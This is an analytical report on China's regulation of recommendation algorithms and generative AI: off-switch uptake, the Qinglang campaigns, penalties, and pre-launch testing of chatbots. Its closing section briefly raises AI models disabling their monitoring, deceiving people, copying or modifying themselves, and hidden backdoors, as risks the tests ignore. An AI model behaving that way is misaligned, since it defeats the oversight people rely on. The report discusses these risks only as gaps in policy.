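If few users switch personalisation off, as Zhang expected, it could be because they like their feeds or because companies have made it hard to leave them. Xu and Cheng offer both explanations for what they call the "algorithm paradox", in which people say they distrust algorithms but keep using them. The first is that users decide the convenience is worth the loss of privacy. The second is that companies steer users with default settings, obscure wording and misleading menus, and users lack the time and information to resist.

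Decent evidence supports the first account. In Xu and Cheng's survey, 40 percent said recommendations helped them find a wide range of information and saved them time. *Making Sense of Audience Change* (2026) reports that some Xiaohongshu users valued personalised feeds for separating people with different interests, so that a change in the platform's overall audience need not affect their own feeds.

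On the night of 31 August 2026, Douyin's feed accidentally stopped matching users' tastes. The *National Business Daily* reported in *抖音推荐算法突然大面积错乱* (2026) that the complaint that Douyin's recommendations were awful to watch (抖音推荐 难看) reached the top of Weibo's trending list, with 550 million reads. Some users admitted that they normally complained about being in an "information cocoon", a feed that shows people only more of what they already like, but did not want to leave it this way.

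This was a breakdown, though, and users had not asked for it. Many kept seeing poor-quality videos even after pressing "not interested", and some joked that someone had stolen their accounts. Carefully chosen popular or recent videos might have annoyed them much less. The same doubt applies to Wang and colleagues' findings, because the company decides what replaces the personalised feed, and Xiong Jie's test of Zhihu showed how thin the replacement can be. People who leave such a feed after three days have shown that they dislike the alternative the company built.

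The obstruction account is strongest at the first two steps. Most of Xu and Cheng's respondents were only vaguely aware that algorithms were involved, and few had read the rules. Xiong, in the commentary that CSIS translated, argued that a function most people can't find might as well not exist. Less drastic controls also sometimes fail. One Xiaohongshu user quoted in *Making Sense of Audience Change* pressed "not interested" every day but kept getting World Cup posts.

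Many users may want to steer their feeds, which neither account describes. The people whom Li, Kuo and colleagues interviewed skipped videos quickly, searched for new subjects or deliberately clicked on certain posts, hoping to change what the algorithm showed them, often towards more variety. An all-or-nothing switch does not let them do this, so low uptake would not show that they were content or had given up. The *China Youth Daily* finding that repetition is the top complaint fits this well, and so does Wang and colleagues' suggestion of letting users adjust the strength of personalisation. The tag controls in Article 17 are closer to what such users want, but there seem to be no public figures on their uptake either.

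Some users would also lose more than others by switching off personalisation. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports an experiment that removed personalisation from some users' feeds, though it did not study China's off switch. Those who had previously seen the most toxic posts looked at 23 percent fewer posts, while those who had seen the least did not cut their use at all. If Chinese users behave similarly, those with the most unusual tastes would be the first to switch back, however the menus are designed. The average uptake across an app could hide this completely.

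On the present evidence, obstruction at the "know" and "find" steps is well supported, and so is real attachment to personalised feeds. What nobody can say is how much each contributes. A few figures would settle most of it, and the companies already hold the data for them or could collect it within weeks:

| Figure | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Users with the switch off, by app and month | Uptake itself, and whether redesigned menus change it |
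| Users who open the page containing the switch | How many people get as far as finding it |
| Users who switch back within 7 and 30 days | Whether the unpersonalised feed is good enough to keep |
| Uptake among users shown a one-time neutral question, compared with those not shown it | How much low uptake owes to people not knowing or not finding |

The second figure can mislead. Most people who reach a page five taps deep went looking for it, so a large share of them will switch off in any app, even if its users are generally content. The one-time question avoids this problem if the company picks the recipients at random. For a large app, showing it to 1 percent of users would be enough, and would spare the rest another pop-up.

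A follow-up could test whether the quality of the non-personalised feed affects how many people switch back. The company would show the existing feed to half of the users who turn personalisation off and a better one, perhaps ranked by popularity with repeats removed, to the other half. If far fewer people left the better feed, the company could no longer cite the earlier reversals as proof that users prefer personalisation.

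The CAC could ask for the first three figures under its Article 28 inspection powers, without any new rule, or add uptake to the filing form beside monthly active users. Publishing them would take a new requirement. A single percentage per app would not show competitors how the ranking works, though companies might still object that the numbers are commercially sensitive. The randomised question is a bigger request, because a company would be inviting users to leave a profitable feed, but a platform whose users are satisfied would lose little revenue.

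## The 2024–2025 campaign on platform algorithms and the record of penalties

On 24 November 2024, the four agencies that had issued the Provisions announced a joint campaign against "typical" algorithm problems on online platforms. The twelve-week campaign targeted repetitive feeds, manipulated trending lists, the treatment of delivery workers and prices that differed between customers.

The campaign belonged to a series called Qinglang (清朗, "clear and bright"), in which officials focus on one kind of fault for weeks or months. The CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen (庄荣文, 2026), counts more than 60 such campaigns between 2021 and 2025 in *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民*, an article for the Party journal *Qiushi*. An earlier campaign, in 2022, also targeted algorithms. The CAC sent the order for it to its provincial offices less than six weeks after the Provisions took effect (translated by DigiChina as *Notice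 on Conducting the 'Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms' Special Action*, 2022).

### Three stages and a checklist

According to The Standard's *China launches campaign to enhance governance over algorithm issues*, companies had until 31 December to inspect themselves and correct any problems they found. Officials would verify the results in January 2025 and finish assessing the campaign's effect by 14 February. Users could report problems, and officials promised to tell them the outcome. One month is enough time for officials to read many large companies' reports and try out their apps, but hardly enough to run long comparisons of their feeds.

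The checklist the agencies attached to the notice is their most detailed public statement of what they expect from a recommendation algorithm. *"清朗行动"视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考*, a compliance guide for companies by the lawyer 蔡明, covers most of it but leaves out the items on delivery workers, which are in the notice itself.

| Subject | What the platform had to do | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive feeds | Let users skip the choice of interest tags, and view and manage the tags; show less of what a user marks "not interested"; remove duplicates | Users can see the controls; their effect takes testing |
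| Off switch | Stop personalising at once, leave normal use unaffected, and not keep asking users to switch it back on | Users |
| Trending lists | Publish the main ranking factors, with examples; keep logs of times, ranks and the data behind each hotness score; detect fake accounts | The public for the explanation, inspectors for the logs |
| Prices | Charge all users the same original price; show how discounts apply; give the true reason when a coupon claim fails | Anyone with two accounts |
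| Delivery | Not cut delivery times until lateness, traffic violations and accidents rise; publish the rules for times, fees and routes | Riders, and the police through accident records |
| Security | Review algorithms and assess models regularly | Inspectors |

The item on trending lists calls for nearly everything missing from Weibo's registry entry. Such logs would let an inspector recalculate the ranking only if they contain the raw counts. A log of final scores would hide any adjustment made earlier in the calculation, and it is unclear from 蔡's account which kind of log the agencies meant.

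The checklist item on turning off personalisation also goes beyond Article 17 of the Provisions, because it requires that normal use be unaffected. An app that offers three new items a day once personalisation is off, as Xiong Jie found on Zhihu in 2022, might now fail that requirement. But the checklist does not define "normal use" and carries no penalties of its own. For several items, including the measures against addiction, companies are told to "summarise" their results and cooperate with inspections, so the first evidence of success comes from the companies.

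### What the CAC reported

The CAC announced the campaign's results on 22 May 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration of China announced measures following special action*). *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms* (Dou, 2025) lists them. Douyin had added a page where users can see what they have recently watched and adjust their preferences. Xiaohongshu had a similar tool and an "Explore More" button for users who wanted to see content outside their usual subjects. Weibo, WeChat, Kuaishou and Bilibili had changed features that affect choice, variety and transparency.

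All of these are new features. Dou's report does not include the number of companies inspected, faults found or penalties imposed, or any measurement of whether feeds had become more varied. The CAC could have measured variety by recording the share of videos in each test account's feed that came from its three most common subjects, once in November and again in February. A CAC official admitted in the announcement that some features worked poorly and that much recommended content was of low quality, and promised regular inspections.

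Investors' first reaction is a poor guide to how much the companies feared the campaign. Fortune (2024) reported that on the next trading day Meituan fell 3.0 percent, JD.com 2.8 percent and Tencent 1.7 percent. But Alibaba rose 1.6 percent, even though it also runs a delivery service and its shopping sites were just as exposed to the pricing rules.

### Douyin explains its feed

Douyin made the most visible response. It announced ten transparency measures in January 2025, during the verification stage, and on 30 March its president, Han Shangyou, launched a website about the algorithm at an internet media forum. According to the trade site ganhuoku.cn, the website describes how Douyin scores each video on several predicted actions at once, which it calls "multi-objective modelling", and breaks up clusters of similar videos before the user sees them.

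Douyin later added an animated demonstration, which 环球网's *抖音上线"算法体验"小程序* describes. Its central step is a "two-tower" model, in which one neural network turns the user into a list of numbers and another does the same for each video. The system multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the products. In an invented example with only two numbers, the first for sport and the second for food, a user is (0.9, 0.1). A football clip at (0.8, 0.2) scores 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, and a cooking clip at (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. Real lists are far longer, and their positions have no such plain meanings. This quick calculation cuts a huge stock of videos to a shortlist, which a slower second model ranks. An "interest clock" adjusts for the time of day, and a slider adds random variation so that the cooking clip sometimes gets through.

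The website explains how feeds work better than anything in the registry. It adds less about Douyin itself, because the company's filing already covered most of the same steps. The most useful addition is about the role of staff. The filing mentions only "intervention", while the website describes first, second and third rounds of review, in which machines and staff check videos more often and more strictly as their audience grows. A creator whose video stalls at a certain number of views can at least learn that a reviewer may be the reason. Neither press account of the site mentions the weight Douyin gives each action or how often reviewers hold a video back.

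Douyin argues on the same site that users choose who becomes famous, since the algorithm only predicts what they will do. This is only partly right, because Douyin decides how much a share counts relative to a video watched to the end, and a different weighting would make different people famous.

The website has had a small audience, with more than two million visits in under a year. Zhuang puts the number of online video users in China at 1.093 billion, so even if every visit came from a different person, fewer than 0.2 percent of those users visited. In April 2026 ByteDance published its first report on the "social value" of Douyin's algorithm as a supplement to its corporate responsibility report, according to 环球网's *字节跳动发布2025企业社会责任报告*. ByteDance chose the topic and the measures itself, so the report is very different from answers to an inspector's questions.

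### What Weibo's chief executive disclosed

Weibo began to attach short labels to topics on its trending list to explain why they were there, as 王 reported in the *Securities Times*. Its chief executive, Wang Gaofei, gave more detail about the list in a speech on 30 March 2025, at a session that a CAC bureau hosted and Douyin helped to organise (李政葳, 雷渺鑫 and 周仕兴, 2025, *今天，我们需要什么样的互联网算法*). He said that 96 percent of the social news topics on the 2024 list came from media outlets. Since that year Weibo had run a scheme with the media to get more "positive energy" topics onto the list and give them more traffic. Weibo also gives extra weight to posts that media outlets have labelled as original.

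The formula in Weibo's filing has no term for who started a topic. The filing could still be accurate, because extra exposure for a newspaper's post raises the number of reads, which the formula counts. But anyone relying on the registry would conclude that the public's interest alone sets the order, while Weibo's chief executive described in a speech a policy of steering that interest.

### Riders' pay and delivery times

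Delivery platforms changed their rules more than the content platforms did. In early 2025, according to 王, Meituan announced eight changes, including protection against fatigue and disclosure of how it allocates orders, and promised to phase out pay deductions for late deliveries by the end of the year. 沈唯 (2026) reports in *中央社会工作部：开展平台算法综合治理，维护新就业群体合法权益* that the system in some cities now stops the clock while a rider waits at a red light.

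By 10 November 2026, 18 platforms in delivery, ride-hailing, couriers and freight had signed agreements on algorithms and working rules covering more than 25 million workers, according to 中国青年网's *18家重点平台完成算法协商，覆盖新就业形态劳动者超2500万* (2026). Meituan and Taobao's delivery arm had abolished fines for lateness. The courier company SF promised 30 days' notice of any major change to pay, and the ride-hailing firm T3 promised to answer drivers' appeals within 72 hours. Staff now review decisions about who was to blame for a problem. Previously, software made most of these decisions.

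These disclosures are more useful than a filing because the people who receive them can test them. A rider knows whether the platform deducted money, and a driver can count 72 hours. Meituan's registry entry contains nothing that riders can check in this way.

The campaign was only partly responsible for the changes platforms made. The Party's Central Social Work Department, which handles policy towards gig workers, says that it and other agencies worked on algorithms with eight large platforms in 2025 and 25 in 2026. The CAC continued its own effort in January 2026 by issuing a "negative list" of banned practices for delivery, ride-hailing, shopping and travel platforms. At a meeting on 3 February, it pressed them to try out the list, according to Trivium China's *CAC unveils algorithm negative list for life services platforms* (2026). In May, MLex's *Meituan, Didi, Alibaba platforms revamp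 algorithms under CAC campaign* (2026) reported that a first round of self-inspection had ended. By then, 14 platforms had made 63 changes and 139 commitments, according to TechNode's *China orders major tech platforms to tighten algorithm rules* (2026). Meituan alone announced 13 measures.

### Three groups of penalties

Published enforcement since 2022 is very uneven across the duties that concern algorithms.

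| Group | What regulators have published | Usual sanction |
|---|---|---|
| No filing, or a false one | Totals from an AI campaign that covered filing among other faults | Action against the product, including removal from stores |
| Missing user rights | The industry ministry's lists of apps, with few recent entries on personalisation | Public naming and a deadline |
| Unlawful or undesirable content | Named cases against large platforms, and mass removals of posts and accounts | Summons, warning, deadline, discipline of staff |

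There appears to be no public decision by a local CAC office against a feed, trending list or dispatch system for failing to file or filing falsely. The closest parallel is a campaign on AI applications that began in April 2026, whose targets included missing filings for large models. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展"清朗·整治AI应用乱象"专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) reports that officials acted against more than 14,000 AI websites, apps and agents in the first phase. That total also covers weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels on AI-generated material, so it doesn't show how many cases involved missing filings.

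The ministry's user-rights lists have moved on to pop-ups and "shake" advertisements, and no published penalty appears to rest on Article 17 alone. Global Neighbours' *Tightening the Rule Book to Make China's Internet Platforms Fairer* found Kuaishou's controls straightforward but Douyin's harder to find, requiring a specific search. The lack of cases therefore can't be because every app makes choice easy.

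The cases in which regulators name large companies are about content. On 20 September 2025 the CAC announced action against Weibo and Kuaishou for letting celebrity gossip and trivia dominate their trending lists, as Li (2025) reported in *Cyberspace body criticizes platforms for harming online environment*. It had acted against Xiaohongshu for the same fault nine days earlier. Each company received a summons, a warning, and orders to correct the problem by a deadline and deal strictly with the staff responsible. The CAC announced no fines.

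These cases are hard to reconcile with the duty to explain an algorithm. If millions of people search for an actor's divorce, the formula in Weibo's filing puts the divorce near the top of the trending list. Weibo would then commit the fault for which the CAC punished it by following its own published method. Article 11 of the Provisions requires suitable content on trending lists, so the CAC had a legal basis, but a company in that position learns to intervene more. None of the three cases depended on whether the company had explained its ranking truthfully.

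Zhuang reports that the content enforcement campaigns of 2021 to 2025 removed 828 million items and acted against 170 million accounts. In September 2026, Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported action against another 5.61 million items, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 sites and apps in the latest phase of the AI campaign.

Content enforcement therefore dominates the public record by a wide margin, but the totals overstate how much more effort regulators put into it. A missing filing counts as one case, while a single rumour can produce thousands of deletions, most of them aimed at users rather than the platform. Regulators also choose which cases to publish. Because a first breach usually ends in a warning, a local office could deal with many unfiled services without the public knowing. The named cases are better evidence than the totals. When the CAC has wanted to make an example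 of a large platform, it has usually done so over content.

### Sanctions that weigh more than the fine

The highest fine in the Provisions, 100,000 yuan, equals about nine seconds of Meituan's 2024 revenue, which was about 337.6 billion yuan. A company that weighed only the fine against the cost of rebuilding a dispatch system would pay the fine.

Other sanctions give companies more reason to comply. A summons (约谈) is a meeting at which officials tell managers what to correct. It carries no financial penalty, but it signals that harsher sanctions may follow, and the instruction to discipline staff puts individual careers at risk. The CAC can also suspend a function, as it did with Weibo's trending list for a week in 2020, or have an app removed from stores, as it did with Toutiao in 2018. Either measure immediately cuts off traffic and advertising.

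Fines under other laws are also far larger. In July 2026 the State Administration for Market Regulation fined the travel company Ctrip 5.179 billion yuan for abusing its market position, almost 52,000 times the ceiling in the Provisions. *加强平台数据、算法等方面监管需要更多"工具"*, an editorial that 第一财经 published in September 2026, counts this fine among the penalties connected with algorithms and reports that Beijing's market regulator had opened cases against Fliggy, Meituan, Tongcheng and Tujia over high commissions and opaque algorithms. The Ctrip case shows how heavily a regulator can fine a platform, but because it was about market power, it is weak evidence of the penalty for concealing how an algorithm works.

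### The legal changes of 2026

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, widened the gap between the penalties for spreading prohibited content and for failing to file an algorithm. It raised the maximum fine for a platform that fails to stop prohibited content from 500,000 yuan to 10 million. Article 31 of the Provisions applies only where no other statute sets a penalty, so a company whose feed spreads banned material faces the larger fine. The filing duty comes from the Provisions, so a company that doesn't file still faces at most 100,000 yuan. The amended law also has a new article on AI that calls for ethical standards and risk monitoring but attaches no penalty to them.

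On 3 July 2026 the CAC published a revised draft of the Internet Information Services Measures, *互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）*, the general regulation for online services and one of the legal bases named in Article 1 of the Provisions. Article 26 of the draft would bar anyone from disrupting the order of online services by publishing, deleting, blocking or down-ranking information or by "algorithmic recommendation", but it doesn't specify what makes a recommendation disruptive. It would also ban using multiple accounts to manipulate trending lists and require platforms to watch for abnormal data and have staff review it.

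Article 26 would help the CAC act against a company that sells places on a list. It would also let officials object to almost any ranking they disliked, and it would not require the company to disclose how the ranking works. The comment period closed on 2 August, and in December Zhuang still listed the revision as unfinished. If the State Council adopts the Measures with heavier penalties, those penalties would take precedence over the Provisions' fine for the same conduct.

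Two other plans would do more for transparency. In July 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and eight other agencies called for platforms to open "necessary" algorithm data to regulators, according to the 第一财经 editorial. Officials with continuous access to this data could check a ranking without waiting for a campaign. The government also plans to amend the E-Commerce Law to allow fines proportional to a company's size and suspension of the business concerned. A fine of 0.1 percent of Meituan's 2024 revenue would be 338 million yuan.

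### Are campaigns a good way to enforce the rules?

Speed is the best argument for campaigns. The network data regulations took almost three years to go from draft to final text, while within six months of the November 2024 notice, the largest content platforms had new controls and Douyin had published an account of how its feed works. Officials could also ask about details that no statute mentions, such as why a coupon fails. The 第一财经 editorial calls the campaign's effect obvious and attributes it to deterrence.

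According to the same editorial, when the CAC reviewed the negative list in May 2026, it complained that some platforms corrected only what suited them or waited for their competitors to move first. The editorial describes a cycle in which officials punish platforms, the fault returns and officials punish them again. The CAC's complaint concerned delivery and travel platforms, so it doesn't show that Douyin or Weibo reversed their 2025 changes. But any company that expects officials' attention to shift in three months has an incentive to wait, and it can launch a feature in time for the inspection and then let it deteriorate.

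杨东 (2026), in the *Qiushi* essay *促进网络平台健康规范发展*, attributes this persistence to three causes. Platforms compete in a market whose rules they also write, traffic brings in money for everyone who helps to generate it, and a single change to an algorithm can affect content, competition, personal data and labour, which fall under separate laws and agencies. 杨 wants duties, including transparency, that grow with a platform's size and influence. After the CAC announced another campaign in July 2026, this time on children and the "toxic" cartoons that algorithms push to them, the commentator 罗江龙 (2026), in *别让算法成为算计孩子的无形凶器*, called for heavy fines and limits on market access because gentle summonses were not enough.

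These critics write in state or officially supervised media, and all of them want regulators to have more power. They say less about regulators' discretion. In a campaign, officials decide which platforms to inspect, when to stop and whom to name, and the companies have little public basis for contesting these decisions. Outsiders have even less information, since they see the list of new features but not the inspection findings.

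In May 2025 the CAC promised routine inspections, which would address much of the criticism while keeping the campaign's detail. That November the Internet Society of China, an industry association, published a voluntary standard for managing recommendation algorithms. The CAC could use the logs its own checklist requires to spot-check Weibo's trending list every month and publish the results, without another campaign.

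## The extension of filing to chatbots and other generative AI

Chatbots are the one kind of algorithm that Chinese officials test before the public can use it, and a company normally cannot launch one in mainland China until they are satisfied. The CAC added this check to the registry it had opened for feeds and trending lists, but wrote very little of the testing process into law.

### The rules that reused the registry

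In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise shows that the deep synthesis rules of January 2023, which cover AI-generated content, repeat the filing and assessment duties of the Provisions almost unchanged. (Bit Wise is a pseudonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology.) The main difference is a separate duty for companies that supply the technology. Baidu, for example, filed its Ernie model once as the provider of a consumer app and website, and again as technical supporter for the products it sells to businesses.

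Seven agencies published rules for generative AI on 10 July 2023, three months after the draft. Article 17 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) applies to services that meet the same undefined test of public opinion properties or social mobilisation capability. These services must carry out a security assessment under "relevant state provisions" and file under the 2022 Provisions. Read literally, Article 17 would let a company launch a chatbot and file within ten working days, as it could with a news feed.

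App stores were already stricter than that. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading store operator announced the removal of nearly 100 apps connected with ChatGPT. The operator told developers their apps lacked the permits that deep synthesis services needed in China, 解 and colleagues reported that August.

| Rules | In force since | What they cover | When the company must act |
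|---|---|---|---|
| The Provisions | March 2022 | Feeds, rankings, search, dispatch | Files within 10 working days of launch |
| Deep synthesis rules | January 2023 | AI-generated text, images, speech and video | Same filing duty |
| Interim Measures | August 2023 | Generative AI offered to the public | Same filing duty in the text; before launch in practice |
| Human-like interaction measures | July 2026 | AI companions and similar services | Safety assessment before launch, and again as the service grows |

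### A large-model filing, step by step

Chinese lawyers describe the result as a dual filing system. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) write in *Cybersecurity 2026* that companies must file both conventional and generative algorithms with the central CAC, and that providers of generative AI services must also file with the provincial office. A product with no generative function needs only the central filing.

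Bit Wise gives the fullest account of the second procedure, based on official documents and on interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. The lawyers sometimes contradicted one another, and all said the procedure kept changing, so details may have changed since.

A company normally starts with the ordinary algorithm filing, which the lawyers considered largely a formality. For some products that is enough. If the product is open to the public, the company then goes through the large-model filing with its provincial CAC office. The lawyers disagreed about whether the company applies on its own initiative or waits for officials to ask. They thought officials read "public" broadly and might include some products meant only for businesses.

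Next, the company assesses its own model and submits a file that includes the self-assessment report, the service agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also creates accounts for officials to use the model.

Officials then question the model themselves. If they dislike the answers, the company retrains or adjusts the model and officials test it again, sometimes over several rounds. Some lawyers said the CAC had hired outside agencies to do the testing, but Bit Wise could not identify them. It is also unclear how much the provincial office decides. Some interviewees said it ran its own tests, while others said it only passed documents to Beijing.

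The central CAC completes the filing and publishes the service's name. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Landscape* says the whole process takes two to five months. In Beijing, officials said in February 2026 that one-on-one guidance had cut the average to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

| Step | Published basis | What rests on practice |
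|---|---|---|
| Ordinary algorithm filing | Article 24 of the Provisions, Article 17 of the Interim Measures | Completing it before launch |
| Security assessment | Article 17, which refers to other state provisions | Treating the 2025 national standard as the benchmark |
| Large-model filing through the provincial office | CAC notices that cite the Interim Measures | A second procedure, separate from the ordinary filing |
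| Keyword list, test questions, labelling rules | The 2025 standard, which is a recommended one | Handing them to officials |
| Testing by officials, in repeated rounds | None that is explicit | All of it |
| Filing number | CAC notices | Withholding it until the tests go well |

Pi and colleagues likewise found no explicit legal basis for the offline consultations and tests. The nearest provision is Article 19 of the Interim Measures, which requires providers to cooperate with inspections and explain their training data and algorithms when asked. It gives officials grounds to examine a model but doesn't require providers to delay launch until the examination is done.

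### What the company has to test

The most detailed published guide to the assessment is a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services and has been in force since 1 November 2025. The GB/T prefix in its reference number marks it as recommended, not compulsory. But according to its introduction, it supports filing and registration, and Pi and colleagues describe it as the de facto benchmark for large models. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped to draft it.

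The company first checks its training data. Before collecting from a source, such as a website or an open data set, it checks a random sample. If more than 5 percent of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy" material, it must not use that source, and it repeats the check after collection. Staff then review at least 4,000 items of each kind (text, images, audio, video) from the finished data set, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable. Software also checks at least a tenth of the data, of which at least 98 percent must be acceptable. A data set of a billion documents could contain 20 million unacceptable ones and still pass, so the check cannot guarantee that a model was not trained on forbidden material.

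The company also draws up a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which it updates every week, and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which it updates every month. The questions have to cover 31 types of risk in five groups. Multiplying the minimum for each type by the number of types shows where the weight lies:

| Group of risks | Types | Minimum test questions | Minimum keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
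| Content contrary to "socialist core values" | 8 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 | 900 |
| Commercial violations, such as breach of copyright | 5 | 100 | None set |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 140 | None set |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services | 2 | 40 | None set |
| Total | 31 | 1,130 | 2,500 |

The first two groups account for three-quarters of the compulsory minimum. The first group includes subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography and false information. The company chooses how to distribute the questions beyond the minimum.

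A model passes only if at least 90 percent of its sampled answers are free of all 31 risks. The standard defines model-generated content as the model's output before any further processing, so a company should not be able to get a bad model through the test by putting a keyword filter in front of it.

The 90 percent threshold applies to the sample as a whole, so a model can pass while failing every question on one topic. If a company tests its model on 2,000 questions and the model gets all 50 about separatism wrong but the rest right, its pass rate is 97.5 percent. CAC officials would be unlikely to approve that chatbot, so their own questions probably set the standard that matters in practice.

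To pass, a chatbot also has to give acceptable answers on sensitive political subjects rather than refuse to discuss them. The company needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The second set has to cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". According to CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated both texts, the drafters based the standard on a technical document of February 2024. That document required a model to refuse at least 95 percent of the first kind of question and at most 5 percent of the second.

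Some requirements protect users more directly. Companies must disclose a service's limitations and summary information about its models and algorithms. They must also give users a convenient way to stop the company from training on what they type, no more than four clicks from the main screen. The Provisions set no such limit for turning off recommendations in apps, and the five-tap routes in Douyin and Amap would exceed it.

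CSET's editor doubts that the stricter parts of the standard are enforceable while Chinese AI companies are competing so fiercely and replacing their models so quickly. The doubt is strongest for the training data requirements, because officials with a test account can see a model's answers but not the documents it was trained on.

### Registration or licence

Scholars disagree about whether to call this system registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who observed that many AI companies no longer need a licence before launch and now only have to register their security assessments with local CAC offices. Sheehan writes that regulators began treating registration more like licensing, withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security. Bit Wise, who quotes both, points out that the distinction matters. A register is a light form of supervision,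 while a licensing system lets the state decide which models the public can use, and could one day serve to control dangerous ones.

The main question is whether officials can turn down a company whose paperwork is complete. The Provisions indicate that they cannot do so for an ordinary algorithm filing, and the lawyers found this filing easy. The same is true of the lighter registration for apps that call a model someone else has filed. Zhang's description fits both procedures well.

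It doesn't fit the large-model filing, where officials test the model, demand changes and withhold the number in the meantime. Bit Wise's evidence supports Sheehan on public chatbots. That evidence is limited because it comes from a small number of unnamed lawyers in the spring of 2024, and companies that found the process easy may have needed less legal advice. But Pi and colleagues, working from official documents and registry data two years later, also classify the system as pre-market approval.

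The CAC has a legal reason to avoid the word "licence". Under China's Administrative Licensing Law, ministries cannot create a new licence by departmental rule, and both the Provisions and the Interim Measures are departmental rules. Calling the process "filing" avoids that restriction. It also leaves a company with little to appeal against. One lawyer told Bit Wise that it is not really possible to fail, because a company that doesn't pass adjusts its model and tries again. Some companies may repeat this for a long time without ever receiving a refusal they could challenge.

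The number of models stuck in the filing process would show how strict the system is, but the CAC publishes only successful filings. In May 2024 the Chinese technology news site 36Kr counted 305 large models in the country, of which about 45 percent had completed the filing and roughly 168 had not. Research institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have wanted to launch them. Even if none of those 60 had filed, more than 100 other models had not completed the filing, some perhaps because they served only business customers.

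Approval has become easier or faster. The CAC had approved 190 services by August 2024, the month its director, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline the process and reduce its cost to companies. The total was 346 by the end of March 2025, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). It reached 748 at the end of that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and 1,245 on 31 October 2026, the latest figure from the CAC (国家网信办). The system is still a licence, because the state can approve many services and still bar those it has not approved.

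The large-model filing is a much stronger form of enforceable transparency than the ordinary one. Officials receive the company's test materials, can check the most important claims by using the product, and can keep it off the market. But outsiders learn only that a service passed, because the CAC does not publish scores, test questions or the changes it demanded.

### AI companions and a duty written into law

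The newest rules codify part of this practice. The CAC proposed measures for "human-like interaction services" in December 2025 and issued them with four other agencies on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the measures apply to AI that imitates a person's character and maintains an emotional relationship with the user, such as a virtual girlfriend. They do not cover customer service bots, work assistants or educational tools.

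A provider must submit a safety assessment to the provincial CAC before launch, and another when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment must cover training data, how the service recognises and responds to users in a crisis, how long people use it and their ages. The user thresholds are sensible because some harms appear only once many people depend on a product. No earlier rule in the series requires a company to reassess a service because it has grown.

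App stores must check that such apps have completed their assessment and filing before listing them. Article 13 of the deep synthesis rules had already given stores a similar duty for apps that generate text, images, speech or video.

The text is still less strict than the practice for large models in two respects. Provincial offices review the reports in writing once a year, and Latham & Watkins' account mentions no requirement for their approval before launch. The fines are also familiar, at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if a company refuses to correct a breach or the case is serious, and up to 200,000 yuan if the breach endangers life or health and causes harm. But a companion app built on generative AI may also need the large-model filing, and one of the 133 services that completed that filing in September and October 2026 was such an app.

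### DeepSeek on two lists

DeepSeek is a useful test of what the filings reveal about a model's capabilities. Pi and colleagues counted two entries for the company, both on the algorithm list. DeepSeek also completed the large-model filing, and Xinhua named it among the 346 services that had done so by March 2025. That probably explains why Trivium, which combined the lists, counted three entries.

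DeepSeek's first entry, from June 2024, came seven months before the release that made the company famous, but it did not indicate how good that model would be. ChinaTalk notes that the large-model count leaves out updates, so readers of the public lists also cannot tell when a service that has already filed becomes far more capable.

Officials may know more, since Bit Wise's sources described continuing contact between the CAC and companies after launch, and the 2025 standard requires a new safety assessment after an important update. But the company carries out that assessment itself, and the standard does not require it to send the result to the CAC. To get warning of a sudden jump in ability, officials would need a report for each major version, with scores on the same tests every time.

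### Weapons, loss of control and models that stay inside the company

The published evidence suggests that these tests are not meant to find models that help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks or evade human control. The standard's 31 types of risk do not name any of these dangers. A recipe for nerve gas might count as promoting terrorism or as other illegal content, but it would be only one bad answer among thousands. Allowing up to one answer in ten to fail may be tolerable for rude or inaccurate replies, but it would be reckless for replies that help someone make weapons.

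The standard's method is also unsuited to finding dangerous capabilities or studying loss of control. It has companies sample a model's answers and classify them. Testing for a dangerous capability would involve removing the model's safeguards, giving it tools and measuring how far it gets with a difficult task. Studying loss of control would involve watching the model work as an agent over many steps, for example to see whether it tries to disable its monitoring. The standard does require regular checks for hidden backdoors and continuous monitoring for attacks on the model, but these only protect the model from people. Officials' private tests could go further, but nobody has published what they cover. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected them to prioritize content.

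Under the February 2024 document, companies were to pay attention to the long-term risks of AI, including systems that might deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves, and the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. The document included no test for these risks, and the passage does not appear in the requirements or the risk list of the 2025 standard. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which reached its second version in September 2025, lists weapons misuse and loss of human control among the risks of AI, but it is guidance, and a company doesn't need to satisfy it to obtain a filing number.

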